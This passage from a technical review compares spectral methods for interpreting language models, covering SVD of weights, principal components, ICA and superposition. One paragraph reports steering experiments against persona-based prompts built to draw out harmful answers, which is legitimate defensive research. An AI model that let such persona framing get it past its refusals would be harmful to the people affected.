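This requires only one run of the model per prompt and no altered prompts for comparison. Franco and Crovella applied it to 256 IOI sentences, starting from three mover heads. The most frequent connections involved 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 heads that the trace could reach in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The other ten may be false positives or parts of the computation that the earlier study missed. The trace leaves out the MLPs.

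With all 64 terms instead of the selected ones, the trace missed most of the known heads. Selecting directions is therefore essential, but this comparison does not show that singular vectors are the best directions to select from.

To test the connections, they removed the selected part of an earlier head's output or added it a second time. They did this either at the source, where it could affect every later head, or only at the input of one later head. Nearly all the removals made GPT-2 worse at choosing the right name, and doubling that part made it better. The edits to one later head's input were tiny, with the vectors before and after generally having a cosine similarity above 0.999.

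As a control, Franco and Crovella repeated the edits with an equal number of the later head's other singular vectors. This control is lenient because they had selected the first set for its large contribution to the attention score, so removing that set had to lower the score. The removal did not have to harm the model's answer, and some edits that lowered the attention of mover head 9.6 improved it. An edit can therefore confirm what one head reads without showing how the whole model uses it.

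The 2025 method makes the search more precise by looking for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a further refinement, ACC++, produces less noisy circuits, and that the signals can often be described briefly in words.

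### Learning which directions a task needs

In *Beyond Components*, Areeb Ahmad, Abhinav Joshi and Ashutosh Modi decompose every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small into singular directions, then train a mask to find the ones that a task needs.

They first add the biases (constant terms) to each matrix as an extra row, and add a matching entry, always equal to 1, to the input vector. A single SVD can then cover both weights and biases. Franco and Crovella do the same for QK matrices. But the size of the extra entry is arbitrary. Using 10 instead and dividing the biases by 10 would leave the function unchanged but generally give different singular vectors.

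The mask assigns each singular direction a number m between 0 and 1. For OV and MLP matrices, the direction receives m times its normal input plus 1 − m times the input from a similar prompt with a different answer. A direction with m = 0 stays active but carries no information about the correct answer. For QK matrices, the mask simply multiplies the singular value. The model's own weights stay fixed while training adjusts the masks to minimise

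KL(original predictions ‖ masked predictions) + λ × (sum of all m).

The first part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the masked model gives every token the same probability as the original. The second part penalises keeping directions.

Besides IOI, the researchers used two tasks. In the pronoun task, the model completes sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she". In the greater-than task, it completes "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year. They counted a direction as kept if its m was above 0.01.

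| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 70% / 79% | 77% |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not given | 33% |
| Pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 75% / 77% | 86% |

GPT-2 small has about 37,000 singular directions in this scheme, so the IOI mask keeps roughly 3,200. That is a small share, but still far too many to study one by one. The reconstruction is good for pronouns but worse for IOI, where accuracy falls by nine percentage points. The low match on the greater-than task is hard to interpret because each prompt usually has several correct years.

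The researchers describe separate roles for individual directions within the mover head 9.6. One responds mainly to the first token in the text. Another gives names an average score of 3.5 and verbs an average of −4.4. A third responds strongly to names, especially when they first appear. Some other interpretations have less support. The researchers say one direction in head 10.0 favours the correct name, but it does so in only 54–59% of cases, when chance would give about 50%.

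The masks also show that a readable direction may be irrelevant to a task. In one head in the last layer, the direction with the largest singular value (22.1) has top tokens that include "herself", "Her" and "She". The pronoun mask still set this direction's m almost to zero, because its average activation was nearly the same for sentences about men (0.76) and women (0.77). Similarly, one direction in head 9.1 picked out the year in 91% of greater-than prompts, but the mask for that task discarded it.

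### Swapping "he" and "she"

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi also intervened on the pronoun directions. They replaced each direction's activation with its average for the other gender, multiplied the resulting change by a chosen factor, and added the result to the final residual stream.

| Factor | "He" predictions changed to "she" | "She" predictions changed to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67% |
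| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The paper's main text reports that such interventions flip the predictions "with perfect accuracy", but this is true of both pronouns only if the change is several times its natural size. At natural size, the directions account for much of the preference for "he", but changing them leaves most predictions of "she" the same, so other parts of the model must contribute to the choice of "she".

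The results with larger factors are weak evidence of how the model normally computes. The researchers chose directions that raise the logits of gendered pronouns, and no layers remain between the edit and the final normalisation, so adding enough of such a direction must eventually change the answer. The experiment also lacks a comparison in which activations are swapped along rotated directions.

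### Would a rotated basis do as well?

A sparse mask does not by itself show that singular vectors are natural units, because training can often find a small useful subset of any large collection of parts. *Beyond Components* states that its learned mask gives a much lower KL divergence than either keeping the directions with the largest singular values or using a "random SVD" baseline, but it gives no numbers for either comparison. It also does not test a learned mask on a randomly rotated basis.

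Such a test would be straightforward. For an OV matrix W without biases, let b₁ to b₆₄ be any perpendicular unit vectors that span the space the head reads. Then

W = (Wb₁)b₁ᵀ + (Wb₂)b₂ᵀ + … + (Wb₆₄)b₆₄ᵀ.

If the b vectors are the right singular vectors, this is the SVD. If they are a random rotation of those vectors, the terms still add up exactly to W, and a researcher can train a mask on them with the same data and penalty. The comparison would show how many terms each basis needs to reach the same KL divergence.

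If a task depends on one or two singular directions in a head, a random rotation would spread the signal over all 64 terms, and the mask would have to keep many more terms. The results from *Talking Heads* suggest this would happen in the inhibition heads. But if the mask mostly keeps or discards whole heads, the rotation would make little difference. Wang and colleagues' circuit contains only 26 of the 144 heads, or 18%, so discarding the other heads would already remove most of the attention directions.

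For the MLPs, individual neurons would be a stricter baseline than a random rotation, because so few of them were enough to carry subject–verb agreement in Llama.

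## What do the principal components of activations capture?

The meaning of the leading principal components depends heavily on which activations a researcher collects. The first component can track a property that controls the model's behaviour when the prompts are carefully matched, but on ordinary text it may only mark the first token of each document. In systematic comparisons, principal components have generally done no better than the coordinates in which the activations are stored, and worse than directions fitted with labelled examples.

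### From activations to components

To compute principal components, a researcher runs texts through a model and records the activation vectors x₁ to xₙ at one layer. If μ is their average, the covariance matrix is

C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

Dividing an eigenvalue of C by the sum of all its eigenvalues gives the share of variance that the corresponding component explains.

Subtracting the average can completely change the first principal component. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) differ only in the second coordinate. If we subtract their average, the first component is (0, 1). Otherwise it is (1, 0), the direction of the average, along which the two vectors don't vary.

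The choice of tokens matters as much. Components computed from every token of running text mix differences between documents with differences in word type and position. Using only the last token of each prompt removes much of this mixing, and averaging over a whole response reduces variation from word to word. The number of vectors also limits the number of components, because n vectors with their average subtracted span at most n − 1 dimensions. A hundred prompts with one vector each give at most 99 components, even if the residual stream has thousands of dimensions.

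Researchers often rescale activations before computing principal components. Standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate has the same variance. This makes the components depend on the axes in which the activations are stored, whereas ordinary principal components rotate with the residual stream. Dividing each activation vector by its length doesn't introduce this dependence.

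### How one coordinate or one token can take over

Suppose activation vectors have 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance is then the same in every direction, so each principal component explains about 0.02% of it. The table gives the share of variance that the first component explains after each of two separate changes. In the first, one coordinate's standard deviation rises to 30. In the second, one token in every 4,096 takes the values 2,600 and −1,500 in two coordinates, and all the other tokens stay the same.

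| Treatment of the data | One large coordinate | One extreme token in 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Average subtracted only | 47% | 68% |
| Each coordinate divided by its standard deviation | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| Each vector divided by its length | 32% | 0.05% |

The extreme token has a squared length of about 9 million. Averaged over 4,096 tokens, this adds about 2,200 to the total variance, more than twice the 1,024 that everything else contributes. The first component therefore points towards that token and separates it from the others. Dividing each activation by its length solves this problem, but not the problem of the large coordinate, because that coordinate is large for most tokens.

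Real models have both problems. The numbers for the extreme token resemble those that *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports for LLaMA2-7B. In that model's middle layers, two fixed coordinates reach about 2,600 and −1,500, while the median activation magnitude is about 0.2. These extreme values occur only at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, such values occur only at the first token.

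The model's accuracy depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the text. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they replaced the values with their averages over many texts, accuracy did not change. A component that follows these activations would therefore reflect a constant the model relies on, and would help little in distinguishing one text from another.

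Outlier coordinates, which arise partly from training with Adam, differ from massive activations in that they are large at many tokens. Sun and colleagues found ten outlier coordinates in LLaMA2-7B, none of which had massive activations. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that between one and five coordinates dominated cosine similarity in the late layers of GPT-2, BERT and two other transformers. After they removed a single coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the old ones.

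These coordinates have high variances as well as high averages, so subtracting the average does not remove their influence. They tended to track a token's position and punctuation. Setting them to zero affected the model's predictions much less than their share of the similarity scores would suggest. Standardising brought the scores closer to human judgements of which words are alike. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend it for any analysis based on similarity.

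Newer models still have this problem. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) attributes a gap between similarity measures in nineteen text encoders to such coordinates, because the gap depended on whether they were present. The paper also cites a 2018 remedy by Mu and Viswanath, who deleted the top few components of word embeddings. This works if the top components are a nuisance, but it would also delete any meaningful ones.

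### The shape of the spectrum

An activation covariance matrix usually has a few large eigenvalues followed by a long tail of smaller ones. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes the decline as a power law, with the i-th eigenvalue roughly proportional to i^(−α). With α = 1, the hundredth component has a hundredth of the variance of the first.

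A power law has no natural cutoff, so researchers who keep only the "top" components have to choose how many to keep. Eigenvalues in the tail are also close together. With α = 1, neighbouring eigenvalues around the thousandth differ by only 0.1%, so a slightly different sample of text can thoroughly mix their components.

To summarise the whole spectrum, Li and colleagues use the effective rank,

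exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of variance that component i explains. If two components explain 90% and 10%, the effective rank is 1.38. If they explain half each, it is 2.

Li and colleagues followed this number through the training of two families of language models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, using the last token of each text at the final layer. The training loss fell steadily, but the effective rank went through three phases:

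- It dropped quickly while the learning rate was still rising, when the models produced repetitive text.
- It then grew two- to threefold. The models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data.
- Later it fell again as variance became concentrated in the leading components. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came in this phase.

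Training after pretraining also changed the spectrum. In a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank rose during training on example answers and on human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After the reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. Li and colleagues suggest that the reinforcement learning narrowed the range of solutions the model explored.

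These are mostly correlations, as the paper acknowledges. It reproduced the phases in a very simple linear model, provided that some tokens were more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than tokens. The rise and fall may therefore reflect the statistics of language more than any particular ability.

Effective rank is also very sensitive to outliers. In the invented example above, the one extreme token would lower it from 4,096 to about 26. Using only the last token of each text reduces this risk, since massive activations mostly occur near the beginning.

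Li and colleagues also deleted components and tested the models on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Removing the top ten lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points in six models, and removing the top 50 did no more harm. The directions with the most variance were therefore almost unnecessary for this task, though they may matter for others. Keeping only the top ten reduced OLMo-2-7B's accuracy from 97.0% to 15.5%, worse than guessing among four answers. This result is less informative, since keeping any ten directions out of thousands discards nearly everything.

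### Waves and horseshoes

Some patterns in principal components come from the method itself and can appear even in data with no structure worth finding. For example, in a high-dimensional random walk, a point takes an independent random step at each moment. Over the whole walk, its position along the first principal component follows half a cycle of a cosine, its position along the second follows a full cycle, and its position along the third follows one and a half cycles.

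For a long random walk, the k-th principal component explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance, so the first three explain about 61%, 15% and 7%. Random steps alone can therefore produce a steep power law with two or three dominant components.

The waves appear because points are less similar the further apart they are in time. Other data with this pattern produce the same kind of waves. Activations often have this property when the inputs have a natural order, such as years, ages, or successive positions in a text.

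Plotting the second component against the first then gives an arch, often called a horseshoe. If the first follows cos θ, the second follows cos 2θ, which equals 2cos²θ − 1, so the points lie on a parabola. A single variable determines where each point falls, although the plot looks two-dimensional. Finding such a curve for the years of a century does not show that the model computes with a wave. A useful control is to run the same analysis on random data whose neighbouring points are as similar as those in the activations. If the curve appears there too, only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

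### Choosing the prompts

A simple calculation shows why the choice of prompts has so much influence. Suppose half the prompts have some property and half do not, and the average activations of the two groups differ by a vector δ. The covariance matrix is then

C = W + ¼δδᵀ,

where W is the average covariance within the groups. If δ has length 4, the property adds a variance of 4 along its own direction. Suppose the other variation along that direction has a variance of 1, for a total of 5, while differences in topic have a variance of 9 along a perpendicular direction. The first component will then be the topic. If the researcher rewrites the prompts to share a topic, and the topic's variance falls to 1, the first component becomes the property. The model has not changed at all.

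Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark studied how language models represent truth. They found that activations for true and false statements separated along the leading principal components when the statements were short and uniform in format. For their interventions, however, they used directions fitted with labels, such as the difference between the average activations for true and false statements.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) designed their prompts to isolate a model's persona, the character it plays in a conversation. They instructed three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. In each role, a model answered the same 240 questions under five instructions. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the suitable responses for each role, which cancelled out most of the variation between questions and words. They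 averaged full and partial performances of a role separately, so they had between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

In all three models, the first principal component had roles such as evaluator and reviewer at one end and fantastical characters at the other. The models' default behaviour as a helpful assistant lay almost at the evaluator end. The ranking of roles on this component was very similar between models, with correlations above 0.92. The third component lacked this consistency, and Gemma's was nearly unrelated to those of the other two models.

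For most of their experiments, Lu and colleagues used a direction they call the Assistant Axis, the default activation minus the average for all fully played roles. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model, so about half or more of its squared length lay along that component. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models more willing to claim a human or mystical identity. Pushing activations towards that end made the models less likely to comply with prompts that used a persona to elicit harmful answers.

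They also tried a gentler intervention, which raises an activation's component along the axis to a minimum value if it is below that value and otherwise leaves the activation unchanged. With the best settings they found, this reduced harmful answers to such prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. The first principal component worked about equally well in their interventions, but they still recommend the difference between averages because the first component may not correspond to this axis in every model.

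This is good evidence that a principal component can be causal, but finding it depended heavily on carefully selecting and averaging the prompts. In ordinary chat responses, the persona components together explained only 19% to 34% of the variance, and Lu and colleagues expect much of the rest to reflect the content and grammar of the response. So principal components of those responses might not have revealed the axis.

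### Finding and steering concepts

Persona is one favourable example. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested many methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. For each concept, they generated 144 short training texts, half of which contained the concept. They scored detection by AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. To steer the model, they added a multiple of the direction to its activations. A language model then gave each response a combined score from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently.

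| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| First component of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first principal component was poor at detecting concepts and at steering the model. Its low score is partly due to how Wu and colleagues computed it. They used only texts that contained the concept and subtracted their average activation, which removes whatever those texts have in common. Taking the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept would keep that shared part. The component instead describes how texts about the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, differ from one another.

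However, including the texts without the concept made no significant difference. The concept then adds variance, but so does every other difference between the texts. The linear classifier steered slightly worse than the principal component, even though it detected concepts almost perfectly. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes AxBench's low ranking of SAEs, which can change depending on how researchers select and label features.

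### Choosing components with a learned mask

AxBench tests only the first component, and a concept could be spread over several later ones. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) allow for this in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, by training a mask to select the components that carry a particular variable, such as the continent a city is on. They run the model on two prompts, copy the selected components from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes when the question is about the continent but stays the same when it is about the country.

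They trained the same kind of mask on stored coordinates and on SAE features. Two other methods show the range of possible accuracy. One transfers the whole activation vector, and the other uses the correct answers to learn a new set of perpendicular directions. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over layers.

| Variable and model | Learned directions | Stored coordinates | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
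|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer in science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| A city's continent, Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 53 |
| Carrying a one in addition, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |
| Answer letter in questions about colours, Gemma-2 2B | 95 | 84 | 57 | 73 | 61 |

Principal components beat stored coordinates in only 3 of 20 comparisons across all the tasks and models, each time by a small margin. One of the three was in the IOI task, where the two methods were almost level. Principal components did worst on the questions about colours, which had only about 100 examples. Mueller and colleagues suspect that this was too few to estimate the components well.

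If principal components were natural units that matched the variables a model uses, those variables should be easier to find with a mask over the components than with a mask over the largely arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream. In these results, they usually were not. The learned directions did better than both, so more suitable directions exist, but choosing directions by variance is a poor way to find them.

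### From variance to non-Gaussianity

Independent component analysis (ICA) first whitens the activations, which makes their covariance matrix the identity matrix I. Variance then can't distinguish one set of axes from another, because QIQᵀ = I for any rotation Q. ICA instead chooses the rotation by looking for directions along which the distribution of values differs as much as possible from a normal (Gaussian) distribution.

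Suppose two independent features s₁ and s₂ are each zero 90% of the time, and otherwise equally likely to be √10 or −√10. The variance is 1 along every direction in the plane they span, so PCA cannot recover them. But each feature's kurtosis across inputs is 10, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, while the kurtosis halfway between them, along (s₁ + s₂)/√2, is 6.5. ICA can therefore recover the original features, up to their order and signs, by searching for directions with high kurtosis. If both features were normally distributed, the kurtosis would be 3 in every direction and ICA could not recover them either.

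ICA also depends less on the choice of coordinates. Whitening removes the effect of any stretching or shearing, and ICA then searches for the remaining rotation. If the best rotation is unique, each input gets the same component values after any invertible change of coordinates, whereas its principal component values can change.

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied the FastICA algorithm to a million activations per layer from GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Outliers again interfered, and the algorithm converged on the raw activations in only two of GPT-2's 12 layers. It converged in eight after Liu and Han divided each activation vector by its length. This normalisation makes ICA less independent of the coordinates, because the normalised vectors remain equivalent only when the original activations are rotated or uniformly rescaled.

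An annotator gave confident labels to 127 of 150 randomly chosen ICA components. A second annotator wrote prompts that should or should not activate each of those 127, and judged 121 of the labels supported and six partly supported. The labels included single words, gaming language and the repetition of an earlier section heading. The annotators did not label principal components or random directions, so these figures do not show how much of the readability is due to ICA.

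Liu and Han compared ICA with principal components on a test from SAEBench, a suite of benchmarks for SAEs. The test picks the few components that best separate texts with some property from texts without it, then trains a classifier on those components alone. ICA consistently beat principal components and was competitive with public SAEs when scores were averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model. A complete set of ICA components spans the same space as a complete set of principal components, so it cannot contain more information. ICA does better because it concentrates the relevant information in fewer components.

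*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results for ICA in a study of factual knowledge in the MLP neurons of Gemma-2 models. In the 9-billion-parameter model, deleting the most active SAE features reduced the probability of the correct answer by about 78%, roughly 1.3 times the effect of deleting ICA components. The SAE features also scored about twice as high for interpretability, measured by how well a language model could predict their activations. ICA was the next best method, ahead of principal components and random directions.

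The two studies used different activations and fitted ICA differently, which may partly explain why their conclusions about SAEs differ. Both sets of results support non-Gaussianity as a better guide than variance. However, like principal component analysis, FastICA returns at most as many directions as the activations have dimensions.

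## What can spectral methods recover when features outnumber dimensions?

When a network has more features than dimensions, an SVD cannot return a separate direction for each feature. It can still find subspaces that groups of features share, if the groups differ in strength. It can also find patterns common to features that occur together. Methods that allow overlapping directions can recover the individual features of small test networks, but their results depend on choices that an SVD does not require.

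### Three features in a plane

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents three features by unit vectors 120° apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Only one feature is present at a time, always with strength 1. The second-moment matrix, which is the covariance matrix without subtracting the average, is then the sum of the matrices fᵢfᵢᵀ, each weighted by how often its feature occurs. If all three weights are 1, the sum is diag(1.5, 1.5). Every direction in the plane is an eigenvector of this matrix, so software will return an arbitrary perpendicular pair.

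If f₁ occurs twice as often as the others, the weights are 2, 1 and 1, and the matrix becomes diag(2.5, 1.5). The first eigenvector is now f₁. The second is (0, 1), the direction of f₂ − f₃, so it captures only the contrast between those two features. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, neither eigenvector matches a feature, and each lies 15° from the nearest one.

Spectral methods can fail to recover features even when there are enough dimensions. If two equally common features lie 60° apart in a plane, the eigenvectors can't match both, because eigenvectors are perpendicular. They point along the sum and difference of the two features instead.

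Both problems arise because very different sets of features can have the same second-moment matrix. If the columns of a matrix W are the feature vectors, each multiplied by the square root of its weight, the second-moment matrix is WWᵀ. Replacing W with WQ, for any rotation Q, leaves WWᵀ unchanged. The three vectors above give 1.5 times the identity matrix, as do two perpendicular vectors with weights of 1.5 each and four vectors pointing to the corners of a square with weights of 0.75 each. The matrix therefore does not determine even the number of features.

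Features that point in opposite directions are a partial exception. Two such features can share an axis, so m eigenvectors could identify up to 2m features if researchers interpret both directions of each eigenvector, as Millidge and Black did with their token lists.

### The toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues designed the small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* to find out when training produces such arrangements. The input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m dimensions and then tries to rebuild it with the same matrix:

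x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance the researchers assign to each feature. Column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, so the correct directions are known in advance and can be used to test any decomposition.

Without the ReLU, the network behaves like principal component analysis. It keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, because the interference from any extra feature would cost more than the feature is worth. The ReLU changes this by removing negative interference. For example, suppose W has the three columns f₁, f₂ and f₃, and b is zero. The dot product of any two columns is −0.5, which gives the following results:

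| Features present | WᵀWx | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network reconstructs a feature perfectly when it occurs alone, at half strength when it occurs with one other, and not at all when all three occur together. This works well if the features rarely coincide. A slightly negative bias b can also remove small amounts of positive interference.

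Elhage and colleagues measure how much room each feature gets by its dimensionality,

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. Each feature in the example gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two-thirds of a dimension. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions that matched regular shapes. Features in opposite pairs had a dimensionality of 1/2, those in triangles 2/3, those in tetrahedra 3/4, and those in pentagons 2/5. The shapes lay in perpendicular subspaces, so features in different shapes did not interfere.

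Elhage and colleagues thought these regular shapes might be partly peculiar to the toy model. If real networks do contain them, the SVD is poorly suited to analyzing them, because all directions within a regular triangle, pentagon or tetrahedron have the same eigenvalue, which makes the individual singular vectors arbitrary.

### From eigenvectors to eigenspaces

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) reply to this objection by studying whole eigenspaces. An eigenspace contains all the directions that share one eigenvalue, so they no longer have to choose arbitrarily among eigenvectors when eigenvalues are tied. They use the frame operator F = WWᵀ, whose eigenvectors are the left singular vectors of W.

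The paper's main example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. The frame operator F is diag(1.5, 1.5, 2). Its eigenspace for eigenvalue 1.5 is the rock-paper-scissors plane, and its eigenspace for eigenvalue 2 is the heads-tails axis. Reordering the features leaves F unchanged, and rotating the space rotates the eigenspaces in the same way.

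Ivanov and colleagues describe a single feature by the share of its squared length that lies in each eigenspace, which they call the feature's spectral measure. Rock lies entirely in the eigenspace for 1.5. In the earlier example with weights of 2, 1 and 1, f₂ has 25% of its squared length in the eigenspace for 2.5 and 75% in the one for 1.5, so its average eigenvalue is 1.75. A feature's dimensionality is its squared length divided by this average, which is about 0.57 each for f₂ and f₃. The first column, √2f₁, has a dimensionality of 2/2.5 = 0.8. The three dimensionalities add up to 1.94, slightly less than the two dimensions available.

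Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the total does equal the number of dimensions, every feature must lie in a single eigenspace:

1. Let ℓᵢ = WᵢᵀF⁺Wᵢ, where F⁺ is the inverse of F on the space that the features span. The sum of all the ℓᵢ equals the rank of W.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ ≤ (WᵢᵀFWᵢ)(WᵢᵀF⁺Wᵢ). Dividing both sides by WᵢᵀFWᵢ gives Dᵢ ≤ ℓᵢ.
3. The dimensionalities therefore cannot add up to more than the rank. They reach it only if Dᵢ = ℓᵢ for every feature.
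4. The two sides of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality are equal only if FWᵢ is a multiple of Wᵢ, which makes Wᵢ an eigenvector of F.

They then trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. The total was close to the number of dimensions throughout. When features were very rare, it fell slightly short and a few features spread across several eigenspaces.

The theorem is less informative when different groups of features have the same eigenvalue. Two triangles in perpendicular planes would both have an eigenvalue of 1.5, so their planes would combine into one four-dimensional eigenspace even though the two triangles do not interact with each other. If every dimension held an opposite pair of unit vectors, F would be twice the identity matrix. The whole space would then be one eigenspace, and every feature would trivially lie within it.

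The method also requires known feature vectors. In the toy model, these are the columns of W, because each input coordinate is a feature by design. In a transformer, the columns of a weight matrix correspond to neurons or to coordinates of the residual stream. A researcher can compute the eigenspaces of such a matrix, but needs a feature's vector to compute its spectral measure, which shows how the feature fits into those eigenspaces. In a language model, that vector would have to come from another source, such as an SAE. Ivanov and colleagues also acknowledge that they have confirmed only in toy models that features use up all the available dimensions.

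### Features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues also tried pairs of features that always occurred together. With enough room, the network represented the two features in each pair in perpendicular directions. With less room, it placed them close together. If it had room for only one direction, it represented (a + b)/√2, the first principal component of features a and b, and dropped the difference between them.

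They also found that features in a correlated set could be nearly perpendicular to each other even when the network as a whole was in superposition. Principal components might therefore work well on a narrow range of inputs that activates only one such set, even if they fail on general text.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested this kind of network on the correlations found in real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia, and the network had to rebuild the list from a smaller number of dimensions. Before the ReLU, the rebuilt value of word i is

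‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ,

where the sum covers all the other words and represents interference. In the earlier toy models, interference was mostly noise for the ReLU to remove. When words occur together, it can help instead. For example, suppose two words always appear together and the network has one dimension, with W = (0.71, 0.71). When both are present, each word contributes 0.5 to its own rebuilt value and 0.5 to the other's, so both come out as 1.

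More generally, if the covariance matrix of the features has rank at most m, the first m principal components can reconstruct every feature exactly, even though there are more than m features and their directions overlap. The squared weights in this solution add up to m, compared with about 1 per feature in a network that uses the ReLU to remove interference, so weight decay favours the principal component solution.

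Prieto and colleagues first demonstrated this with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle. Networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in the circle that principal components would give. Networks with six to ten dimensions placed them in opposite pairs, and a network with 12 dimensions gave each feature a direction perpendicular to the others.

In a 1,000-dimensional network trained on Wikipedia, the vectors for the months formed a circle in their first two principal components. A linear decoder could recover the months almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). The word "December" helped rebuild "Christmas", while the contributions of all 12 months together nearly cancelled out. Context mattered even more for "Beatles", which the network could hardly rebuild when it was the only word in the input. Interference from other words improved its reconstruction in 81% of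 the test passages that contained it, but the ReLU was still necessary to prevent false alarms in similar passages without the word.

Leading components are therefore most likely to be meaningful when a few patterns account for most of the correlations between features, and when the network has few dimensions or strong weight decay. Even then, they describe what related features share, such as a season, rather than individual words. Many features do not meet these conditions. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to a modest R² of at least 0.5, but another 4,073 words required a nonlinear decoder.

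The shared pattern may also reflect the text more than any computation. Prieto and colleagues found the same circle of months by applying principal component analysis directly to the word data, without a network. They contrast this with networks that need a geometric representation to do their task, such as one that learned to give the compass direction between pairs of US cities. No pair appeared more than once, so correlations between cities could not explain the network's map-like representation. They used labelled examples to find the directions in this representation that correspond to latitude and longitude. Keeping only those directions reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%.

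### What sparse autoencoders gain

An SAE can distinguish sets of features that have the same second-moment matrix because it uses the fact that few features are present at once. In the earlier example of three equally common features in a plane, an SAE whose dictionary contains f₁, f₂ and f₃ can rebuild f₁ with a total strength of 1. If all three dictionary directions are rotated by 30°, rebuilding f₁ takes strengths of about 1.15 and 0.58, or 1.73 in total. The SAE's penalty on strengths is therefore lower for the correct dictionary, even though both dictionaries have the same second-moment matrix.

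The same penalty makes the result depend on the size of the dictionary. Suppose a network represents an angle using a whole plane, so its activations point in every direction in that plane. With three evenly spaced dictionary directions, rebuilding a vector of length 1 takes a total strength of up to 2. With four directions the maximum is 1.41, and with 12 it is 1.04. Adding directions keeps reducing the penalty, although the network still represents only one angle. Researchers call this division of one feature into many dictionary directions feature splitting.

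In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured splitting in transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. They compared a dictionary of about 4,000 directions with one of about 32,000. Of the directions in the smaller dictionary, 57% had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with more than one direction in the larger one. Some of the extra directions were therefore versions of existing ones.

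### Splitting the weights into overlapping pieces

Parameter decomposition applies the idea of a large, sparse dictionary to the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, point out that an SVD cannot recover the toy model's features even in principle, because it has too few terms. But W can also be written as one term per feature,

W = W₁e₁ᵀ + W₂e₂ᵀ + … + Wₙeₙᵀ,

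where eᵢ is the input direction for feature i. For the triangle, this sum has three terms, while the SVD has two. Both sums equal W exactly. The advantage of the longer sum is that when only the first feature is present, one can delete the other two terms with almost no effect on the output.

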